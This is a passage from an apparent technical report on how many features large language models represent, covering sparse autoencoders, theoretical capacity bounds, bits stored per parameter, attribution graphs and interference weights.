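Another difficulty is that some features may not be single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because each could vary independently and be a feature of its own. A position on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates restrict each other.

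GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and they do the same with the months. Researchers found these circles by grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

A dictionary can describe a circle with four entries, one for each end of two axes, but most points then need two active entries. With more entries spaced around the circle, every point lies close to one of them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on an artificial circle. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape in more dimensions.) The quantity that training minimises kept falling slightly as they added entries, levelling off only after dozens.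 For some higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling until there were at least 10,000. The extra entries divide the same shape more finely and don't represent new concepts.

Michaud and colleagues worked out what this could do to a large dictionary. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n entries reduces its error in proportion to n^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare. A small β means that extra entries on the same shape go on being slightly useful for a long time. If N is the number of entries and D is the number of different features they cover, then for large N

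D ∝ N when α < β

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β < α

In the first case, a dictionary twice as large covers twice as many features. In the second, common shapes take up a growing share of the entries. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the researchers' rough estimates, a dictionary ten times larger covers only about five times as many features (own calculation). In one of their simulations, only the most common feature was curved, yet a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features.

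They left open whether real dictionaries behave like this, and some evidence suggests they don't. When the artificial features varied in strength, as real ones do, autoencoders converged on about two entries per dimension, and adding more brought no improvement. In public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few entries pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, whereas many would if they were crowded onto one curve. The frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet also held up to 12 million live features, which would be surprising if tiling had accounted for a rapidly growing share of them.

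The best example from a commercial model is how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. Many documents have a fixed line width, so the model must count the characters in the current line to predict a line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) reports ten features that together cover counts from 1 to 150. For instance, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The model's average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance.

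Depending on what is counted, the model has one feature here (the position), six (the dimensions), ten (the dictionary entries) or 150 (the possible values). All four counts are accurate, but only the third would appear in a dictionary count. That count is fairly stable here. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in very similar ways, so the number of pieces did not keep growing with dictionary size. Some splitting did occur, with several features covering the same stretch of the line but responding differently depending on the line's width. Gurnee and colleagues described the fragments as a "complexity tax" on interpretation. A geometric description can reduce this tax, but finding one takes a lot of a researcher's time and is hard unless the quantity is already known.

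Weekdays look similar but seem to work differently. Bussmann and Leask reported that a single weekday feature in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary splits into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary with 49,152 entries, which also has some features that cover several days. If the circle of weekdays were a continuous scale of time, counting seven features would be no more correct than counting seventy. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for a continuous scale, since phrases such as "early morning" moved the activity slightly towards the previous day.

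Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Moving it halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size off the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the days of the week formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words.

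Seven is therefore a reasonable count for weekdays, and a dictionary with thirty entries around that circle would overcount. Position in a line has no equally natural number. Researchers needed a separate study to tell the two cases apart, and nobody knows how many other curved features a frontier model has.

### Dictionaries with several levels of detail

The count partly reflects the model itself. For example, the earthquake features in the two larger Sonnet dictionaries did not come from splitting a nearby feature in the smallest one. The "make sure" feature in GPT-2 is a similar case on a smaller scale. The models contained this information, but the smaller dictionaries left it out. Researchers need a way to add missing concepts without breaking up the general ones.

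Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ entries must reconstruct the activity as well as they can on their own. The first m₂, which include those m₁, must do the same, and so on up to the full size. Leaving out a minor term, training minimises the sum of all these errors:

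L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x is the layer's activity and x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ entries. The early entries have to be general, because a short list must work for every text. They also can't leave gaps for later entries to fill, because the short list must reconstruct x without those entries.

In ordinary dictionaries, a general feature can stop responding to examples that have their own entries, a problem called absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-entry dictionary had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the 1,000-entry version, "Lily" had its own entry and the general feature no longer responded to it. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the nested design kept general features active where an ordinary autoencoder's became inactive. On Gemma 2 2B, the nested design reduced absorption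 considerably but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. Its performance on practical tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

This makes larger dictionaries more useful, but it doesn't settle how many features there are. Researchers still choose the sizes of the levels, or the distribution they are drawn from, so a nested dictionary gives a count for each level but no reason to prefer one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features from one run to the next, and lists differences in sparsity as another source of variation. The main gain for counting is that researchers can state the level of detail along with the number.

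### Which counts can serve as bounds

The 12 million live features for Claude 3 Sonnet can serve as a lower bound on how many entries a complete dictionary of the same kind would need for that layer. A different kind of description might need fewer, for instance by recording a curve once instead of listing its pieces.

Twelve million is too high to be a safe lower bound on the number of distinct concepts, because some entries are slices or combinations of others. Bussmann and Leask reported that 35% of entries were new in much smaller dictionaries. If the same share of the 12 million were distinct, about 4 million would remain (own calculation). This is a rough guess, because nobody has measured the share for Claude 3 Sonnet.

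Neither the full count of 34 million entries, which includes dead ones, nor a total across separate layers sets a bound on the number of features in the model. The frequency rule's figure of a billion doesn't set one either. The model may represent concepts rarer than the chosen cutoff, so the number could be higher, but a list that avoided splitting features might be shorter.

No dictionary trained so far gives an upper bound on the number of features, because each larger dictionary has revealed more. An upper bound would have to be derived from the network itself, based on how many directions a layer can keep distinct and how much information the parameters can store.

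## How much a network can hold, in theory and in measured bits

We can bound the number of features by considering what it takes to compute with them and how many bits the parameters can store. Both limits are tighter than the one given by the geometry of a layer, which is far too loose.

### Directions at almost right angles

Superposition relies on directions that overlap slightly. Suppose any two directions in a layer with n dimensions may have a cosine similarity between −ε and ε. Kainen and Kůrková, in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, prove that the number N of directions that fit is then at least

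N ≥ e^(nε²/2)

With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.2, the bound guarantees about 485 million directions (own calculation), with the angle between any two of them between 78 and 102 degrees. Kainen and Kůrková also describe how to build a set of more than 16.6 million, using vectors with only ten nonzero entries each.

*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof that the growth is exponential. Each coordinate of each vector is set to +1/√n or −1/√n by a coin toss. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is then an average of n random signs, which mostly cancel. The chance that it falls outside the tolerance is at most 2e^(−nε²/2), or about four in a billion in the example above. This argument alone guarantees that 1,000 dimensions can hold a set of about 22,000 vectors with every pair within the tolerance (own calculation). Each added dimension lowers the bound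 on that chance by a constant factor, so the guaranteed size of the set also grows by a constant factor.

The result is very sensitive to the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees only 148 directions in 1,000 dimensions, which is useless because 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions exist. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, warns that standard results of this kind tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. Large models are wider than that. Meta's LLaMA-2 70B has a width of 8,192, for which the formula guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with ε = 0.1 and about 10⁷¹ with ε = 0.2 (own calculation). Nobody supposes that a model holds that many concepts, so the number of available directions doesn't give a useful upper limit on how many it holds.

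The number of features active at once matters more. If k features are active along random directions in a layer of width d, a reading of any one feature picks up interference of about √(k/d). The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. In a layer 8,192 wide, that many would add an error of about 0.17 to a reading that should be 0 or 1 (own calculation).

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for later units to detect, for every pair of stored features, whether both are active. If m features are stored and relatively few, k, are active, the required width is between 2k log m and 16k log m. The multiplier depends on the units' thresholds and on whether the average number of errors must vanish or it is enough for every answer to be right almost all the time. In the most favourable case, a layer of width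 d can store up to e^(d/2k) features. For a width of 8,192, that is about 10⁸⁹ with 20 active features, but only 37 million with 235 (own calculation). Even 37 million is too high, because this short formula breaks down when so many features are active.

This isn't a firm upper limit for a real model either. Li and colleagues assume random directions and features of equal strength, and they require every possible pair to be readable. A trained network could do better by assigning well-separated directions to features that often occur together. They also give every pair its own output unit, so their result covers the width needed for storage but not the resources needed for computation.

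### Features that the weights must compute

A feature affects a model's behaviour only if a later part of the network uses it. Theorists study this with logical ANDs, which are active only when both inputs are active. The Dallas example has roughly this form, because the model should favour "Austin" when "Texas" and "capital" are both active.

One neuron can compute the AND of two inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative results set to zero, is active only when both inputs are 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how to compute many ANDs with far fewer neurons than ANDs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that read two particular features shows whether both are active. When few features are active,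 other pairs seldom activate the same neurons, so the average is close to 1 if both features are active and close to 0 otherwise. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a layer needs about √m neurons for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a layer of width d can work with about d² features.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Their construction uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the lower bound on neurons is nearly tight for this task.

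The proof rests on counting. Suppose that changing the parameters of one architecture can make it compute any m′ chosen ANDs in any order. There are m′! orders, and B bits can distinguish only 2^B settings. If a layer has an n × n grid of weights that carry c bits each, then

log₂(m′!) ≤ c n²

The left side is roughly m′ log₂ m′. The right side contains a square because a layer's weights connect n inputs to n outputs. This bound grows slowly enough to be useful, unlike the geometric bound.

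The usual rule of thumb estimates the number of features in one layer as the square of its width, which is about 67 million for a width of 8,192. This leaves out both the logarithm and the bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, close to what experiments have measured, the inequality allows about 6.3 million features for a single 8,192 × 8,192 grid of weights. The MLP in a GPT-style layer has eight times as many weights, which raises the figure to about 45 million (own calculations). The estimate is therefore best read as "tens of millions". The dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 12 million live features, falls in the same range, but Anthropic has not published that model's width.

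The limit depends on strong assumptions. One is that each feature is on or off and depends on just two others. A feature that combines ten inputs takes more bits to specify, so fewer such features would fit. Another assumption is that the order of the outputs matters. When it doesn't, Adler and Shavit can prove only weaker limits, and they say their main result may overstate the constraint.

A more serious problem is that the proof applies to an architecture that can compute any member of a large family of functions, whereas a trained language model computes one function. Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument. If training on each sufficiently different shuffling of a text of r words produced a clearly different model, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof, and the premise can't hold at current scales. A text of ten trillion tokens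 would require more than 400 trillion bits, while a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each contain 16 trillion (own calculation), so many shufflings would have to lead to the same model.

The limit also need not apply to functions with a simple pattern. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a layer of width d makes the AND of every pair of its roughly d² input features readable, or about d⁴/2 ANDs. For a width of 8,192, that is more than 10¹⁵ (own calculation, again ignoring logarithmic factors). This is consistent with the counting argument, because when a layer computes every pair, no bits are needed to specify which pairs to compute. Hänni and colleagues also prove that random weights make all pairs readable if the inputs are not in superposition.

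A direction can reliably track a concept even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, and Hänni and colleagues urge caution about how many dictionary features a model uses. The square of a layer's width limits how many features its weights can be specifically set to compute. A list of everything that could be read from the layer might be vastly longer, but most of it would be irrelevant to an explanation of the model.

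There is little evidence that trained models get near the limit. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The toy model in *Compressed Computation* (2025), trained to compute all pairwise ANDs, does not approach the theoretical limits, but it had plenty of parameters and only its neurons were restricted, so it doesn't show how close training could get. The constructions that come close to d² also work only when very few features are active. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows two, and each additional active feature roughly doubles the required width, so it could never handle 235 active features.

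### What changes with depth

Small errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues inserted a layer that reduces them after each layer that computes. With this design, a deep network of width d handles about d^1.5 features at each step instead of d². For a width of 8,192, that is about 740,000 features instead of 67 million (own calculation). The required width also grows with the square of the number of active features. With 235 active features, that square is about 55,000, far more than 8,192, so their theorem gives no guarantee for a model like this.

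Adler and Shavit's construction removes the error completely within a few layers, and one can chain any number of copies while staying near the square of the width. The drop to d^1.5 therefore seems to come from the first method, not from depth itself.

Every layer has its own weights, so each can compute new features. At a limit of 67 million features per layer, the 80 layers of LLaMA-2 70B could compute at most about 5.4 billion (own calculation). The residual stream carries earlier results forward, so a middle layer may contain features that dozens of earlier layers computed. An estimate of a billion features in one layer, such as the frequency rule gives for concepts that occur once in a billion tokens, is therefore consistent with a limit of tens of millions on what one layer can compute.

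For a whole model, it is simpler to count parameters than widths. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to the number of features a network computes. For an illustrative model with a trillion parameters at 2 bits each, the inequality allows about 58 billion ANDs. A trillion ANDs would need about 38 trillion bits, more than twice what the parameters hold at 16 bits each (own calculations). If the argument carries over to language models at all, billions of separately computed features would fit easily in a model of this size, but trillions would fit only if most of them followed from some common pattern.

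### Bits stored per parameter

The figure of 2 bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a randomly chosen name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, plus a city of work determined by the employer. They turned these facts into short biographies and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did.

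After training on each fact 1,000 times, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape. After 100 times, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Splitting the model into 32 "experts", so that it used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, reduced the capacity by a factor of only 1.3. Many large models use such a design, so this small reduction is reassuring for estimates about them.

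Useless text reduced capacity much more. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Rare facts scattered across ordinary web text may therefore need many more parameters to store than the figure of 2 bits per parameter suggests.

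Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no facts or language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 in all. A model's predictions make it possible to encode a memorised string in fewer bits, and the saving measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

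Both results look solid for the conditions tested, and they don't conflict. Random tokens let a model use its whole capacity for copying, whereas the biographies required it to store facts in a form that it could retrieve by name. But Morris and colleagues measured capacity only on models with up to 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to small transformers that had to memorise random labels, and reported a lower figure of about 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure is probably lower because of the task, since a label contains little information and the model must still tell the examples apart.

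| Experiment | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented facts, each met 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented facts, each met 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens, 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens, 32-bit training | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.8 |

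None of these is a strict upper bound. Training may not pack information as efficiently as possible, so each experiment measures what a model stored, and a better method might store more. The only certain upper bound is the size of the file, 16 bits per parameter at the usual precision.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, summarises the earlier work as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites Lu and colleagues' estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li expect 7 billion parameters to be enough for the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Wikidata lists many facts that an encyclopedia leaves out, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that conversions from parameters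 to real-world knowledge are imprecise.

### From bits to words

At 2 bits per parameter, the illustrative trillion-parameter model would store 2 trillion bits. If an English word carries 10 bits, that equals 200 billion words (own calculation). The 2-bit figure is extrapolated far beyond the range in which it was measured, and the 10-bit figure is an assumption.

Ten bits is enough to pick each word freely from a list of 1,024, but words in real English are more predictable than a free choice. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used guessing experiments in 1951 to estimate that printed English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. That is about 3 to 7 bits per word, at 5.5 characters per word including the space. At that rate, the same 2 trillion bits could encode about 280 to 600 billion words of ordinary text (own calculations).

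Prose that explains facts is even less dense, if only the facts are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain about 20.5 billion words, and believe these hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word. One of their sample biographies has a similar density. It uses 54 words to convey choices worth about 48 bits, not counting the person's name, because most of the words are padding such as "she completed her education with a focus on". At 0.7 bits per word, writing out 2 trillion bits would take about 3 trillion words (own calculations).

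The figure of 200 billion words therefore assumes writing much denser than normal English. The lowest measurement of storage and the densest writing give about 80 billion words, while the highest measurement and the loosest writing give about 5 trillion (own calculation). Two hundred billion is a round number towards the lower end of that range.

A frontier model trained on far more text than it can store presumably devotes a large part of its capacity to general patterns rather than facts. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one five-hundredth of a bit per token (own calculation), so it cannot have stored more than a tiny part of the text word for word. In their experiments on real text, models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With more text,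 the models memorised less about individual passages and learned more general patterns.

A limit on how much a network can store is also different from a limit on how long an explanation of it would be. The 20 million invented people amount to about a billion bits, enough to fill half a billion parameters at the measured rate (own calculation). A description that included every birth date would need the whole list, but an explanation of how the model gets from a name to a birth date would be about as long for a thousand people as for 20 million, provided that the model handles them all in the same way. If it handles many of them by separate routes, as it does with "Dallas" and "Austin", the explanation has to describe those routes too, and measuring bits per parameter doesn't show how many there are.

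## From the graph of one prompt to the wiring of the whole model

Counting the routes through a model requires tracing them, and researchers mostly do this one prompt at a time. Their main tool is the attribution graph, the kind of diagram that revealed the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The work required for a full set of traces would depend on how large these graphs are, what they miss and how much the graphs for different prompts overlap.

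### Building a graph

The original model is hard to trace because its neurons are nonlinear. When several inputs together push a neuron past its threshold, there is no unique way to divide credit among them. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs with their cross-layer transcoder. The only nonlinear steps left between the output of one feature and the input of the next are attention and the normalisation that rescales activity at each layer.

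The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record how strongly each token position attends to each earlier one and how much each layer rescales its input, and freeze these numbers as constants. Each feature then has a linear effect on the next feature's input. The error terms that correct the copy are also constants.

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active at three positions appears as three nodes. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

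A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is how active the source is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The connection strength is the sum of the contributions from every path between the directions s writes and the direction t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin" (invented numbers), the arrow has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

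All the arrows into one target can be computed with a single backward pass through the model, the kind of calculation that training uses to adjust parameters. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced such circuits with simpler transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended them to models that also take images. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that builds the graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

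The next step is pruning. An arrow may be strong and yet lead nowhere, so Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output over all paths. They take the absolute strength of every arrow and rescale so that the arrows into each node sum to 1. If M is the resulting table, M² gives the strength of all two-step paths, M³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

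B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. The ranking is a fairly good guide to the real model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later ones, and the rank correlation with the influence in the graph was 0.72.

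The researchers did the last step, grouping features, by hand. The 18-layer test model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merged the three. For another prompt, they put a feature in a "Michael Jordan" group, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because it did the same job there as the rest of the group. The labels in a finished diagram therefore describe what features do on one prompt, so one can't simply copy them into a parts list for the whole model.

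### How large one graph is

The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens. With 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, its graph has about 2,350 feature nodes and at most 2.8 million arrows between them. Arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones and never to an earlier position, so the maximum is closer to 1.5 million if the features are spread evenly over the layers (own calculations). Both figures are consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that even short prompts can produce millions of arrows.

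Pruning typically cuts the nodes by a factor of about 10 and the arrows by about 500. That often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which is still too much to take in at once. The researchers published four versions of the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the abbreviation of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Pruning threshold (share of influence kept) | Nodes | Completeness score |
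|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that are still in the graph. The rest comes from error terms or from nodes that pruning removed. (Arora and colleagues' test of the same name measures something else.) Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by about ten times as much per node (own calculation). A person can study 27 nodes in one sitting, but a graph that small leaves out four-tenths of the input to the important nodes.

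A stricter measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. It is stricter because one poorly explained step makes the whole path poorly explained. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the test model completes with "telephone", the pruned graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 by this measure.

The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, and Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of arrows becomes "prohibitively large" for long texts. A reasoning model can easily write 10,000 tokens before it answers. At 235 features per token, the graph would have 2.35 million nodes and up to 2.8 trillion arrows, a thousand times the nodes and a million times the arrows of the Dallas graph. At four bytes per arrow, the table would fill about 11 terabytes, and computing it would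 take more than two million backward passes, each over a long text (own calculations).

One raw graph would cover the whole text, since later tokens can't affect the activity at earlier ones. But pruning depends on the output being explained, so a full account would need 10,000 pruned graphs, one for each token. At 55 nodes each, that is 550,000 nodes to look at, many of them repeats (own calculation).

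In practice researchers limit the number of nodes in the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps 4,096. For the 10,000-token text, 7,500 would be 0.3% of the nodes. That may or may not be enough. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review of circuit research by several organisations, list it as an open question whether a few positions dominate such graphs or the computation is spread over many. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by building a separate graph for each step of the reasoning. It then compares the overall structure of the graphs for sound and faulty steps, which is a much more modest aim than explaining every token.

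### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention makes the arithmetic work, but for some prompts it removes what we want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but omits the step that selected 1945.

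Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on the activity at the position that is looking (the query) and at the position it looks at (the key). If one writes both as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ Wᵢⱼ + terms for constants and errors

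Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activities of feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side, and Wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention. In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the key-side features for such names in those heads only, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the correct option.

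The drawback is that one has to count pairs of features. With 100 active features on each side, a single head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 terms. A ten-token prompt has 55 pairs of positions, and a model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads. That makes about 2.8 billion terms, a thousand times the number of arrows in the raw Dallas graph (own calculation with round numbers). Most of these terms are negligible, but a person or a program has to find the ones that aren't.

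The arrows also involve a trade-off. The number of paths through chains of attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues used dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer, which limits each arrow to one head at a time. But this makes influences through the MLPs nonlinear, and an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt in question. Their method also does not automatically explain why a head did not attend to other positions, which matters because positions compete for its attention. The OpenMOSS group has a different approach that replaces the attention components with sparse features too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now supports this approach on the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

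Inactive features are a harder problem. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive, but the graph contains only active features. For a ten-token prompt, including the inactive ones would add nearly 300 million nodes to the graph's 2,350 (own calculation). Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works well if one already suspects what to compare.

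Error terms, finally, have no incoming arrows, so every trace that reaches one stops there. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, almost every node on the scrambled words in the graph was an error term, so nobody could trace what had set off the refusal. This is a problem for studying safeguards, because the transcoder is likely to fit worst on text unlike its training data, and attempts to get around safeguards often use such text.

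### Connections that hold for every prompt

One way to avoid tracing endless prompts is to read the global weights. For the direct route through the residual stream, the global weight between two transcoder features is

V(s→t) = (sum of the directions s writes before layer t) · (direction t reads)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two directions are similar. Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each pair would take 1.8 petabytes. A billion features would form 500 quadrillion pairs (own calculations). The actual totals are slightly lower because features in the same layer don't connect.

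Most of these numbers seem to be interference, meaning accidental connections that arise from sharing one residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections a central issue for anyone moving from single examples to a model's general circuitry. The team studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

Ameisen and colleagues checked how often large weights go unused. They took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model's transcoder, computed all their connections and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The sample may have missed rare but real uses. With 88 features active per token, it could have included only about 1% of the model's 50 trillion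 pairs, even if no pair had occurred twice (own calculation).

The correction for how often two features are active together, in the version that Ameisen and colleagues preferred, is

V′(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E means the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active together, the average of a_s a_t is zero and the connection disappears. Besides exaggerating some tiny weights, the correction has a blind spot for inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, and the filter deletes a connection precisely because it works. The formula also covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Adding routes through attention would mean computing a separate weight for every head, and even that would miss chains of heads.

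The best measurement of how much wiring is left after such filtering comes from a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million global weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, more than a hundred for each parameter. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, and whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

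Turner and colleagues scored each weight by its effect on the model's output probabilities, then deleted weights starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the error by 0.07 nats, lowering that probability by about 7%. Interference is therefore abundant and can be removed with little effect on predictions. But this model can barely write, and the remaining 30% of its 331 million weights is still 99 million.

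They also estimated how much each weight in a random sample helped or harmed the model's predictions. Keeping 90% of the total help would require about 2.4% of all the weights, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%. That is roughly 8 million and 45 million weights, or 3 and 16 times the number of parameters (own calculation). The estimate does not account for the combined effect of removing many weights at once. If the same ratios held for a model with a trillion parameters, its wiring list would have 3 to 16 trillion entries. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates a one-layer result by a factor of more than 300,000.

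Turner and colleagues think the units are a bigger problem than the filter. The same model's wiring can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another, and tokens may be too fine a unit if the model works with languages or parts of speech. Better units could make the list much shorter, but nobody has found them.

### Two-digit addition

Focusing on one narrow skill makes the wiring more manageable, because one can ignore the features that skill doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, which form about 4.3 million pairs instead of 50 trillion (own calculation). Most of the connections in the restricted graph made sense.

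The features fall into three groups. Some respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as ending in 6 or being close to 59. Others work like entries in a lookup table and respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The rest respond to a property of the sum, such as ending in 5 or being near 92. For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

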